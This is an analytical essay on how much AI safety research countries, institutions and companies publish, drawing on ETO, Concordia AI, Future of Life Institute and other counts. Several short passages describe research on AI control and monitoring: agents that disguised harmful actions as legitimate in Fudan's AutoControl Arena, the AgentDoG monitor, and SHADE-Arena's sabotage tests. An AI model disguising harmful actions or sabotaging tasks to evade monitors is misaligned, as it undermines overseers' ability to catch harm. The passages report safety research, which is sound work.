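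Both sets of figures come from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly publications. They differ mainly in how they treat papers with no known country. Stanford HAI includes these papers in its total, and they made up 39.3% of it in 2024. Hung's shares cover only papers with known affiliations, about 51% of the AI publications in OpenAlex. Excluding papers with no known country from Stanford HAI's total would raise China's share to 29% and the American share to 12%. Hung puts China's share at 33% in 2024, so the adjustment removes about three quarters of the difference between the two figures for that year.

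The rest probably comes from differences in method. Hung's data use fractional counting and Stanford HAI uses whole counting, and the two have different rules for deciding which papers are about AI. Hung's figures for 2025 are also provisional, because OpenAlex adds some papers late.

In Hung's data, China caught up with the United States between 2005 and 2006, then led for a decade. The two were close again in 2016 and 2017, and China has pulled away since 2020.

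ETO also puts China well ahead, with 459,932 AI papers from 2019 to 2024 (25% of the world total) against 261,681 (14%) for the United States. China has 33% of the highly cited papers and the United States 24%. ETO's *The state of global AI research*, which covered 2017 to 2022, had the United States leading that category by 36% to 31%, though ETO's later changes to its affiliation data may account for some of the reversal.

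### The activity index

In 2024, the news site Semafor reported ETO's finding that safety made up 5% of American AI papers, 1% of Chinese ones and 2% worldwide.

The activity index is the safety share of a country's AI papers divided by the safety share of the world's AI papers. An index of 1 means that the country's share equals the world's. The percentages Semafor reported give an index of 2.5 for the United States (5% / 2%) and 0.5 for China (1% / 2%).

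Those two results are rough because rounding has a large effect on such small percentages. A reported 2% could be anything from 1.5% to 2.5%, and a reported 5% anything from 4.5% to 5.5%, so the American index could be anywhere from 1.8 to 3.7.

Dividing a country's share of the world's safety papers by its share of the world's AI papers gives the same index with less rounding error. For 2017 to 2022, the United States had 40% of the safety papers and 18% of the AI papers, for an index of 2.2. China had 12% and 25%, for an index of 0.48.

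By the same calculation, ETO's latest tables imply about 1.84 million AI papers worldwide from 2019 to 2024, of which about 3% are safety papers.

| Country | AI papers, 2019–2024 | Safety share of its AI papers | Activity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 261,681 | 4.5% | 1.5 |
| Germany | 66,723 | 3.9% | 1.3 |
| Canada | 44,181 | 3.4% | 1.1 |
| United Kingdom | 77,219 | 3.2% | 1.0 |
| France | 40,424 | 2.9% | 0.9 |
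| Italy | 42,216 | 2.5% | 0.8 |
| Japan | 57,389 | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| China | 459,932 | 1.5% | 0.5 |
| India | 186,797 | 1.2% | 0.4 |

Even under ETO's broad definition, less than 5% of American AI papers and less than 2% of Chinese ones are about safety. An American AI paper is about three times as likely as a Chinese one to concern safety. If Chinese researchers had written safety papers at the American rate, they would have produced about 20,800 in these six years instead of 6,772, and China would have published far more safety papers than the United States.

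China's index is not unusual among the large Asian producers of AI research. India's is lower and Japan's is about the same. South Korea published 47,772 AI papers but is not among the top ten countries for safety research, so its index can be no higher than about 0.6.

The true gap between China and the United States may be wider than threefold. When ETO tested its safety classifier, about 27% of the articles it flagged were not about safety. If these errors were spread evenly over all other AI papers, China would have more of them because it publishes more AI papers. They would account for roughly 3,800 of China's 6,772 flagged papers but only 2,100 of the 11,829 American ones, and the true American rate would be nearly six times the Chinese rate. This is an extreme case, since the classifier presumably makes most of its mistakes on papers close to safety.

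### Comparing years and databases

The gap has been narrowing in relative terms. Between 2019 and 2024, China's safety output grew by 365% and its total AI output by 119%, so the safety share of its AI papers roughly doubled. American safety output grew by 66% and total AI output by 35%, so its safety share rose by less than a quarter.

If growth was steady, safety research rose from about 0.9% of Chinese AI papers in 2019 to 1.9% in 2024, and from about 4.0% to 5.0% of American ones. On these estimates, the American share was 4.4 times the Chinese share in 2019 and 2.6 times in 2024, but the gap stayed at about three percentage points.

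The American index fell from 2.2 to 1.5 between ETO's releases, but this is much weaker evidence of change. The fall comes mainly from a drop in the American share of safety papers, and ETO's corrections to its affiliation data probably explain much of that drop. China's index was 0.48 in both releases.

The numerator and denominator of the index also need to come from the same database. Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* reported 273,900 Chinese AI publications in 2024. That is more than Stanford HAI's worldwide total of about 258,000, of which China's share would be about 46,000.

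On the steady-growth estimate, ETO has about 2,100 Chinese safety papers for 2024, which is 1.9% of its own total for Chinese AI research. Only this share means much, because ETO looks for safety papers among the same AI papers that it counts in the total. Dividing the 2,100 by the count in Yicai Global gives 0.8%, and dividing it by Stanford HAI's count gives 4.6%, which is close to the American level.

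### Does China simply work on different kinds of AI?

China might publish little safety research because its researchers concentrate on branches of AI where safety rarely comes up. ETO's subject tables allow a partial test of this explanation. The percentages below overlap because ETO can place one paper under several subjects.

| Subject | Share of Chinese AI papers | Share of American AI papers | American share divided by Chinese share |
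|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 43.7% | 23.9% | 0.5 |
| Robotics | 13.9% | 14.5% | 1.0 |
| Natural language processing | 7.5% | 11.4% | 1.5 |
| Large language models | 8.1% | 7.6% | 0.9 |
| AI safety | 1.5% | 4.5% | 3.1 |

Computer vision, the analysis of images and video, is the one large subject in which China and the United States differ greatly. China published 201,008 papers on it, more than three times as many as the United States.

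China's focus on computer vision can't explain the whole gap. Even if no vision paper in either country were about safety, safety would make up 5.9% of the remaining American papers, more than twice the 2.6% of the remaining Chinese ones. The real effect of China's focus on vision is probably much smaller than this calculation assumes, because a good deal of safety research is about vision systems, including much of the work on images altered to fool a classifier.

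The other subjects explain even less. Robotics takes up almost the same share of AI research in both countries, although ETO's earlier post described Chinese researchers as more focused on it. Natural language processing takes up a modestly larger share of American research.

China also published 37,377 papers on large language models, nearly twice as many as the United States. These models are the systems behind chatbots and the subject of much recent safety work.

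Medicine is a better candidate for explaining the gap, since papers on making diagnostic systems explainable can count as safety research, but it can't explain all of it. In ETO's announcement of the 2026 tables, American authors contributed to 21% of nearly 200,000 papers on AI in medicine and Chinese authors to 15%. Medical papers therefore make up about 16% of American AI research and 6.5% of Chinese AI research. For that difference to explain the whole gap, about a third of all medical AI papers would have to be about safety. That would be more than 60,000 papers, but ETO counts only about 56,000 safety papers across all fields.

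The mix of subjects therefore accounts for some of the gap but probably not most of it. A more exact estimate isn't possible because ETO's tables do not show how many safety papers fall under each of the other subjects. A finer breakdown might explain more of the gap, since two countries can publish equal shares of robotics papers and still work on different kinds of robot.

### Robustness, explainability and alignment

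China's position also varies by safety topic. The most direct comparison is somewhat old. For *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), Toner and Acharya used a map of science from CSET, ETO's parent organisation, that groups papers into clusters based on citations between them. They searched for clusters containing safety keywords, read samples of titles and abstracts, and dropped any cluster in which less than 40% of the sampled papers seemed relevant.

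The eight remaining clusters contained 15,197 papers, estimated to be less than 1% of AI research. This share is lower than ETO's figures partly because the study covered only three areas.

- **Robustness** (6,154 papers) was China's best area. Its output grew rapidly between 2018 and 2020, as did that of the United States, which still published clearly more. Most of this work concerned adversarial examples, inputs that someone has designed to make a system fail.
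- **Interpretability** (5,004 papers), the study of how models reach their outputs, was China's weakest. The United States led, the European Union was a close second and China was much further behind.
- **Reward learning** (4,039 papers), in which a system learns what its goal should be from people instead of receiving a fixed one, fell in between. China grew substantially from 2015 to 2019 and ranked third, behind the United States and the European Union.

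The clusters include some irrelevant papers and miss relevant ones, so these rankings are approximate. They also largely predate the boom in language models.

Newer figures suggest that China has remained strong in work related to robustness. ETO's *Adversarial machine learning* counts 8,984 papers from China between 2019 and 2024, compared with 6,064 from the United States. China's output doubled over the period, while American output fell by 9%.

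These papers can't all be safety research, because there are more of them than China has safety papers in total. The subject probably includes generative adversarial networks, which produce images by training two models against each other and usually have nothing to do with attacks or failures. Chinese researchers are therefore very active in a neighbouring field, but the figures don't establish that China has overtaken the United States in robustness. Even that field makes up a slightly larger share of American AI research (2.3%) than of Chinese (2.0%).

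Whether China has caught up in interpretability matters more for the overall gap. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counted safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026 and found that interpretability was the largest topic, followed by alignment training, adversarial robustness and red teaming. If Chinese researchers still publish as little on interpretability as they did in CSET's clusters, they are missing from the largest area of safety research at these conferences. The post also found that the safety share of accepted papers had risen more than 25-fold, so a ranking based on work up to 2020 may no longer describe the field.

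China also appears weak in research on fairness, judging by the bias papers that Shrestha and colleagues counted.

There is less evidence on alignment. It was the most common topic in Concordia AI's database, but the database covers only Chinese work, so it doesn't show how China compares with other countries. Reward learning is the closest of CSET's three areas, though Toner and Acharya themselves doubted how well it fitted. Much of the work in the reward learning clusters was about robots that learn a task by watching a person do it, and the researchers often wanted to make robots respond better to users rather than to solve the problem of specifying goals safely. China's third place in reward learning is therefore only weak evidence about its work on aligning language models.

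## Which institutions publish the most?

Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh contributed to 646 AI safety papers between 2019 and 2024, more than any other institution in ETO's data but only about 1% of the world total. Tsinghua University came second with 588, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a national network of research institutes, came third with 494.

ETO lists the ten institutions with the most safety papers and, separately, the ten with the most highly cited safety papers. Four institutions appear on only one list, so some of their figures are upper or lower limits.

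| Institution | Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Highly cited articles | Highly cited share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | United States | 646 | 90.3 | 126 | 20% |
| Tsinghua University | China | 588 | 56.5 | 145 | 25% |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | China | 494 | 50.9 | 83 | 17% |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | United States | 452 | 73.5 | 86 | 19% |
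| Stanford University | United States | 445 | 71.1 | 93 | 21% |
| University of California, Berkeley | United States | 412 | 84.4 | 87 | 21% |
| Google | United States | 363 | 199.5 | 119 | 33% |
| Georgia Institute of Technology | United States | 358 | 53.0 | 73 or fewer | 20% or less |
| Technical University of Munich | Germany | 340 | 27.5 | 73 or fewer | 21% or less |
| Microsoft | United States | 326 | 99.7 | 86 | 26% |
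| Nanyang Technological University | Singapore | 326 or fewer | not given | 75 | 23% or more |
| University of Washington | United States | 326 or fewer | not given | 73 | 22% or more |

Tsinghua has more highly cited papers than any other institution, with 145 to Carnegie Mellon's 126. A quarter of Tsinghua's safety papers are highly cited, compared with 13.5% for China as a whole. Tsinghua contributed to about 9% of China's safety papers but 16% of the highly cited ones.

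Tsinghua's highly cited papers draw fewer citations than those of its American rivals. They average 163, the lowest figure among the ten leaders in that category, while Google's average 540. Age probably explains some of the difference, since Chinese safety papers are newer on average.

Google's papers in the highly cited tenth account for nearly nine tenths of all citations to its safety research, and its other 244 papers average only about 33 citations each. The remaining papers from Carnegie Mellon and Tsinghua are cited about equally often, averaging 24 and 22 citations.

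### Companies

| Company | Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | United States | 363 | 199.5 |
| Microsoft | United States | 326 | 99.7 |
| IBM | United States | 241 | 45.0 |
| Amazon | United States | 194 | 59.0 |
| Tencent | China | 162 | 73.6 |
| Alibaba Group | China | 125 | 77.9 |
| Meta | United States | 124 | 70.5 |
| Robert Bosch | Germany | 93 | 59.6 |
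| Nvidia | United States | 83 | 61.2 |
| Baidu | China | 76 | 63.1 |

The American lead over China is larger among companies than in total output. The six American companies published 1,331 papers and the three Chinese ones published 363, as many as Google alone. The ratio is about 3.7 to one, compared with 1.75 to one overall. These sums count a paper twice if two of the companies wrote it together.

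However, companies publish too few papers to explain the national gap. Subtracting all their papers from the national totals would lower the ratio only to about 1.6, and the real effect would be smaller because many company papers also have university authors.

The Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent average more citations per paper than any American company in the table except Google and Microsoft, even though Chinese safety papers overall average fewer than American ones.

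### Changes since ETO's earlier releases

A different institution has led the highly cited list in each of the Emerging Technology Observatory's three releases. Google led for 2017 to 2022, ahead of Stanford and MIT. Carnegie Mellon led for 2018 to 2023, and Tsinghua leads for 2019 to 2024.

The ranking by total papers has changed even more abruptly. For 2018 to 2023, ETO ranked Google first, Carnegie Mellon second and Stanford third. Tsinghua was fifth, and the other nine institutions in the top ten were American. In the next release, Google fell to seventh, the Chinese Academy of Sciences rose from outside the top ten to third, and the Technical University of Munich entered at ninth.

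Lower output alone can't explain how far Google fell. Google was ahead of Carnegie Mellon in the earlier release and is 283 papers behind in the current one, but the two releases cover the same years except that 2024 has replaced 2018. Carnegie Mellon averaged about 108 safety papers a year, so it is hard to see how replacing one year could have made that much difference.

The likely cause is that ETO replaced its affiliation data in 2025, which probably also explains much of the fall in the American share of safety papers. The new software may have credited some of Google's papers to its foreign subsidiaries, which have their own entries in the registry that ETO uses. It may also have credited the Chinese Academy of Sciences with papers whose authors named only one of its institutes. Both explanations are guesses, because ETO has not published the corrections for each institution.

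China's rapid growth would have moved Tsinghua and the academy up the ranking anyway, but probably not this far in one year. The current ranking is likely to be more accurate than the previous one. A change in an institution's rank between the two is poor evidence that it has become more or less active.

### Why Anthropic, OpenAI and the safety institutes are missing

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, two of the leading developers of AI models, appears on any of ETO's lists. The tenth-ranked company had 76 papers in six years, or about one a month, so neither can have had more than that. Robert Bosch, a German maker of car parts and household appliances, had 93.

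Non-profit research institutes are also missing, and so are government AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. An institution needed 326 papers to reach the overall top ten, about one a week for six years. That threshold favours large universities with many researchers in computer science and engineering.

The government institutes also had little time to publish. The United Kingdom, the United States and other countries launched theirs only in the two years before June 2025 (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). China's self-described counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), began in February 2025, after ETO's data ends.

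CnAISDA is unlikely to rank highly in future either. Singer and colleagues describe it as a coalition of existing institutions whose main job is to represent China abroad, and it does not appear to be set up to test models itself. Its members already work at places such as Tsinghua, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*, so ETO would presumably credit their papers to those employers.

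The breadth of ETO's definition also affects the counts. Besides robustness and explainability, it covers testing AI systems where people will use them, and research on AI systems that coordinate with humans or other non-AI agents. A paper on whether a driver-assistance system recognises pedestrians in the rain would easily qualify. The definition usually excludes research agendas and is less likely to include papers that mainly reframe a problem or pose questions for later work. This probably lowers the counts for small institutes, since much of their work is setting out new problems.

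The definition includes Anthropic's and OpenAI's technical work on alignment, but it also includes many more papers on other subjects, so a company needs more papers to reach the top ten. Missing addresses and unpublished research may lower both companies' counts.

A narrower selection gives a different order. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists 21 outputs from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind, 13 from OpenAI and six from Meta. The reviewers chose these outputs as examples, so the counts do not establish which company publishes most. But Anthropic has the longest list and is not among ETO's top ten companies, which suggests that ETO's ranking is a poor guide to who works on frontier AI safety.

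### Frontier safety research in China

Concordia AI's database is a better guide for China, because it covers only frontier AI safety. The number of papers it records each month has risen nearly tenfold since 2023.

| Period | Frontier safety papers a month | Key research groups |
|---|---|---|
| April–October 2023 | about 6 | 13 (October 2023) |
| November 2023–May 2024 | nearly 15 | 11 (May 2024) |
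| 2024 as a whole | 18 | 24 (December 2024) |
| June 2025 | about 36 | not given |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 (July 2026 report) |

The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from Concordia AI's July 2026 report, as described in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The 2024 average comes from Concordia AI's review of that year. Because the monthly rate had been steady, Concordia AI suggested that interest might have levelled off.

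Output then doubled. The database had more than 700 papers by November 2025, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). At the monthly rates for 2023 and 2024, about 280 would date from before 2025. That leaves at least 420 for the first eleven months of 2025, or about 38 a month, so June 2025, with 36, seems typical of the year. No similar check is available for April 2026, and its 57 papers may be unusually high, since researchers often finish papers just before conference deadlines.

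Frontier safety is still a small part of Chinese safety research. At 18 papers a month, China would have published 216 frontier safety papers in 2024. That is about a tenth of the roughly 2,100 safety papers it published that year under ETO's broad definition, assuming steady growth.

The number of key groups is harder to interpret than the number of papers. To qualify, a group must have at least one researcher who is among the last two or three authors, who usually guide the work, on at least three frontier safety papers. When Concordia AI adopted this stricter rule in 2024, it dropped five of its original 13 groups for publishing too little, merged two at Tsinghua and added four, leaving 11 groups.

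By December 2024 there were 24. Concordia AI suggested that more researchers were making frontier safety their main focus. That may be true, but the database had also roughly doubled since May. If papers from the whole period counted towards the three required, more researchers would have qualified because more time had passed.

The number of groups rose only from 24 to 28, although monthly output had roughly tripled. Either most of the extra papers came from groups that already qualified, or Concordia AI made its rule stricter again.

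Universities host 20 of the 28 groups, according to EconoTimes. Companies play a smaller part, although the number of company laboratories among the key groups grew from two to five during 2024. Arb Research believes Chinese AI companies often make no attempt at safety, but finds that academic safety research in China is growing.

Concordia AI treated the standing of the groups' leaders as a sign that their safety work would be good. In eight of the 11 groups it identified in May 2024, a leading safety researcher had a best-paper award or nomination from a major conference, or ranked among the top 2% of scientists in the field by citations. The awards and citations could be for work on any subject, so they are better evidence of the researchers' general ability than of the quality of their safety papers.

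### Shanghai AI Lab and the other leading groups

Shanghai AI Lab co-authored about one in ten of the papers in Concordia AI's database. If that share held throughout, the lab had contributed to about 70 papers by November 2025, far too few for ETO's top ten. Yet its share of Chinese frontier safety papers is slightly larger than Tsinghua's share of Chinese safety papers, broadly defined.

The lab is a government-backed institution that mainly aims to support China's AI industry and make technical breakthroughs. Safety is not its stated focus, according to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The lab has a dedicated safety programme, but it also develops its own family of language models, InternLM, as ChinaTalk points out. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs the AI safety working group of TC260, one of China's main standards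 committees, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026).

Much of the lab's safety work consists of tests for models. It runs OpenCompass, a widely used evaluation platform that includes safety tests from other groups. Its own SALAD-Bench has questions on biological and chemical harm, malware and psychological manipulation. FLAMES, another of its tests, combines ordinary standards of harmlessness with Chinese values such as harmony.

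Alignment and robustness were the most common subjects among the Chinese groups in 2024. Yang Yaodong's work at Peking University included methods for using a weaker model to correct a stronger one. A Tsinghua group and the company RealAI studied whether altered images could mislead Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V. ByteDance's Responsible AI team worked on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model.

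Interpretability made up a much smaller share. Concordia AI attributes this partly to its database excluding papers on smaller models, which many interpretability researchers study, so the count may understate Chinese work on the subject. The number and share of interpretability papers rose in 2024. In March 2026, Shanghai AI Lab published a paper on the internal origins of moral indifference in language models.

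By 2026, many groups had begun studying agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Concordia AI found 17 papers with "agent" in the title in 2024, and its newsletter described a large number of such papers in early 2026.

One of these papers, from Shanghai AI Lab, introduced AgentDoG, a model that monitors another AI system's actions. Besides labeling an action safe or unsafe, which is all many such monitors do, it identifies where the risk came from, how the agent went wrong and what harm could follow. It outperformed GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro at diagnosing failures. The lab released it in three sizes, with a test set of 500 human-checked agent interactions involving about 1,575 different tools.

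A team at Fudan University built AutoControl Arena to reduce the work of creating realistic tests for AI agents. Test environments written by hand are reliable but slow to make, while those generated by a language model are quick to make but may be inconsistent. AutoControl Arena runs the files, databases and tools as real code, and uses a language model only for the parts that can vary, such as dialogue. In these tests, weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones sometimes disguised harmful actions as legitimate.

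Researchers at Tianjin University built AIR, a system for responding to an agent's failures. It detects an incident while the agent is running, guides the agent through containing and repairing the damage, and writes a new rule to block similar failures. It succeeded more than 90% of the time at each stage in tests on agents that write code, operate computers or control physical machines.

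## Why does each institution publish so little?

Carnegie Mellon University published 646 AI safety papers from 2019 to 2024, or about 108 a year. That is 1.1% of the roughly 56,000 papers in ETO's data. The ten institutions with the most papers have a combined count of 4,424, which is at most 8% of the world total because a paper with authors at two of the ten is counted twice.

These shares are a little too low because some papers are missing addresses. If 21% of safety papers lack author data, as in ETO's corpus as a whole, Carnegie Mellon contributed to about 1.5% of the papers with known authors, and the top ten institutions together contributed to at most 10%.

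Whole counting has the opposite effect, since an institution gets full credit for a paper even if only one of its researchers is an author. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities, and credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors. This cut the counts by about two-fifths. A similar cut would leave Carnegie Mellon with about 390 safety papers, or 0.7% of the world total.

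The leading institutions have a larger share of the most cited safety papers than of all safety papers. ETO's figures imply that there are about 5,500 highly cited safety papers worldwide. Tsinghua University contributed to 2.6% of them, and the ten institutions with the most highly cited papers together contributed to at most 18%.

An institution may publish few safety papers because few of its researchers study safety, while its share of the world total is low because many other institutions publish safety papers too.

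### Safety is a small part of AI research

Only about 3% of AI papers worldwide are about safety, so even the largest producers of AI research publish few safety papers. The Chinese Academy of Sciences published nearly 20,000 AI articles from 2017 to 2022, more than any other institution, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory. But it contributed to only 494 safety papers from 2019 to 2024.

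Dividing one figure by the other gives 2.5%, which is probably too high because the figures cover different periods. China's six-year total of AI papers rose from about 300,000 to 460,000 between the two periods. If the academy's output grew at the same rate, it published about 30,000 AI papers from 2019 to 2024, and about 1.6% of them were on safety, close to the Chinese average of 1.5%. The estimate is rough, partly because ETO replaced its affiliation data in between.

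At the American rate of 4.5%, the academy would have published nearly 1,400 safety papers, more than twice as many as Carnegie Mellon. Even that would have been only about 2.4% of the world total.

The leading institution also has a small share of AI research as a whole. The academy published 20,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, less than 2% of the 1.2 million published worldwide. Institutions publish few safety articles because safety is a small part of AI research, but this does not explain their low shares of the total, because the total is small for the same reason.

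Safety's share of papers at the main conferences has grown. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Its definition of safety was much narrower than ETO's, covering work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems but leaving out most work on the robustness of ordinary models. Papers that met this definition rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025.

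Well over half of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva found appeared in 2025, after ETO's data ends. Leading universities may therefore publish considerably more each year now than they averaged from 2019 to 2024.

### Many institutions and many small groups

ETO does not publish the number of institutions with at least one safety paper, but its figures give a minimum. If 21% of safety papers lack author data, about 44,000 have known authors, and at least 40,000 of those came from outside the top ten institutions. No institution outside the top ten has more than 326 papers, so at least 120 others must have contributed. The real number is surely much higher, since few of them can have published close to 326.

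More direct figures are available for a neighbouring subject, foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) reports 4,851 papers on them from 611 academic institutions and 1,425 from 163 companies. The average was about eight papers per academic institution and nine per company.

Output varied widely around those averages. The standard deviation, a measure of how far institutions typically are from the average, was about 17 papers for universities and 29 for companies. Most institutions published only a handful of papers, while a few, led by Google and Microsoft, published a great deal.

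Safety research in ETO's broad sense probably comes from at least as many places, because a researcher can study the robustness or fairness of a small classifier on modest equipment, whereas foundation models are expensive to train. Nobody appears to have measured this directly.

The way universities organise research also keeps each university's count low. A professor usually leads a small group and chooses its subjects, so a university's total depends on many separate decisions. Many well-known university groups in AI safety, including Sharon Li's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Yang Yaodong's at Peking University, have about ten members. As an illustration, if a group of that size published five safety papers a year, 22 such groups would account for Carnegie Mellon's 108 papers a year, so that total need not come from one large programme.

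### How many people work on safety full time?

According to informal estimates, about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025 at roughly 70 organisations, an average of about nine people each. The estimates mainly cover organisations that describe their work as AI safety, so they miss many academics and several Chinese groups.

These 600 people cannot have written most of the papers in ETO's data, which average more than 9,000 a year, or about 15 per person. Most of the authors must study safety only part of the time, or work on subjects such as explainability without calling themselves safety researchers. A shortage of full-time specialists could limit research on frontier safety, but it does little to explain ETO's broad count.

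The leading companies employ a large part of this small workforce. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for safety staff and estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had 373 in total. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees, so about 3% worked on safety. The columnist Parmy Olson published the estimate in March 2026, in a column that Mint reprinted as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*

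Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic. It counted generously, including people on temporary fellowships and outsiders who report faults for a reward, but it could easily have missed employees with no public profile. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called the estimates too low, but none supplied its own figure. Anthropic added that all its main teams do safety work.

Arb Research similarly estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies. But it estimates that more than 500 people, mostly at such companies, work on what it calls iterative alignment, repeatedly adjusting a model to improve its answers. Much of this work also makes the model a better product. Counting these people as safety researchers could add hundreds to the size of the field.

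### What Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish

The three leading American-owned AI companies each publish about one paper a month on the risks of advanced AI. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 such papers in total from January 2022 to July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and arXiv for technical research that could help developers build systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They counted a paper if a company published it on its website or employed its first author.

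The researchers read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to one category. The largest category was improving the use of human feedback in training, with 31 papers, followed by interpretability with 19, robustness with ten and safety evaluations with nine. No other category had more than three.

Two categories had no papers from companies: safety when several AI systems interact, and control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if its goals conflict with its developer's. Companies have since begun to publish on control. Arb Research's list for 2025 includes SHADE-Arena, Anthropic's test of whether AI agents can commit sabotage and whether monitors notice.

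A later count gives a similar rate. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists company research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misaligned AI. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce the dangers of powerful technologies, extended an earlier list by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
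|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together published 114 of these papers in 41 months, or 2.8 a month. Delaney and colleagues' figure works out to 2.6 a month. The two lists use different criteria, so the close match may be partly luck, but neither is evidence that the companies publish nearly as many papers as a large university.

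These companies have a fair number of safety staff for each paper they publish. Anthropic, for example, had 119 safety staff and 20 listed papers in 2025, or about one paper for every six people. Many of those people presumably test models, build safeguards or investigate misuse, and seldom write papers.

Companies also have reasons to keep results to themselves. Delaney and colleagues point out that safety research can make a model more capable, so publishing it may help competitors. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful. Details of a defence could help attackers get round it, and some results could be useful to foreign governments. A more ordinary reason is that writing a paper takes time.

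Delaney and colleagues did not measure how much research the companies hold back, so these are possible causes of the low counts. The evidence from publication trends is mixed. Strauss and colleagues found that published generative AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, particularly steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that the company may have withheld work for competitive reasons or moved staff from research to its Gemini models.

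Google DeepMind's safety papers also fell, from 13 in 2023 to nine in 2025, but the three companies' combined total rose from 22 to 38. Even if companies became more secretive about AI research in general, these three did not publish less safety research overall.

### Safety work that never becomes a paper

Paper counts miss some of the most substantial safety documents that companies publish. Developers often release a system card with a major model, reporting how they tested it and what risks they found. Arb Research notes that OpenAI's system cards run to about 60 pages and contain a large amount of its public safety work. The Future of Life Institute leaves such documents out of its list of research, and Strauss and colleagues also exclude them, so a 60-page system card can add less to a company's total than a four-page workshop paper.

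Blog posts are another gap in ETO's corpus, which consists of scholarly articles and so should include other work only when the researchers also release it as a paper. Many safety researchers publish early or negative results on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. Arb Research went through all of a year's posts there as well as papers. Its list of outputs also includes software, such as Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models, and the results of an exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models.

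Omitting software and data may matter less than it seems. The Future of Life Institute was willing to list code, tools and model weights, but found that companies almost always release them with a paper. The main omissions are probably system cards and posts.

Even a formal paper can be missing from a database. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, so they collected the company's work from its website. Their data also lacked a well-known OpenAI paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. They counted 17,709 citations for OpenAI's generative AI papers, so including this one paper would have raised the total by nearly three quarters.

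Differences in where research is published may also explain why Silva found so few papers on catastrophic risks. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 72% are on interpretability, red teaming or alignment training. Only 28, or 1.3%, are on control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Silva concludes that the field publishes very little on the catastrophic risks that it uses to justify itself.

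Few papers at these conferences cover this work, but developers also do it and usually report their tests for dangerous capabilities in system cards. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment partly because of the breadth of its tests. Silva also gave each paper only one main topic, so a paper on interpretability that examined deception might count only as interpretability. It is unknown how much of the gap these two factors explain.

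### Is frontier safety research more concentrated?

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together contributed to less than 1% of the safety papers in ETO's data, but a narrower definition of AI safety makes a few companies look much more important.

No one has published a worldwide count of frontier safety papers by institution, but two existing counts can be roughly compared. For 2023, the Future of Life Institute listed 22 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, equal to 14% of the 160 safety papers Silva found at the ten conferences. The equivalent figures were 6% for 2024 and 3% for 2025. These are not true shares because some company papers never appeared at a conference and the two counts use different definitions.

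Even so, the comparison suggests that the three companies' share of the narrow field is several times their share of the broad one, but is shrinking quickly as others take up the subject. Most papers on frontier safety now seem to come from elsewhere.

The concentration is much clearer in citations. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities, which included Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and MIT. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic each had only a little over 60 papers on any generative AI topic in about five years, after adjustment for shared authorship. OpenAI's papers averaged 278 citations and Anthropic's 131, compared with 22 for the universities.

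The companies' fame and the wide use of their models may explain some of those citations. Strauss and colleagues also chose the 11 institutions in advance because they were prominent, so the result shows that influence is uneven among the leaders but does not measure any company's share of the whole field.

In China, research does not seem much more concentrated when safety is defined more narrowly. Shanghai AI Lab's share of frontier safety papers is only slightly larger than Tsinghua's share of safety papers broadly defined.

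### Do low counts mean low effort?

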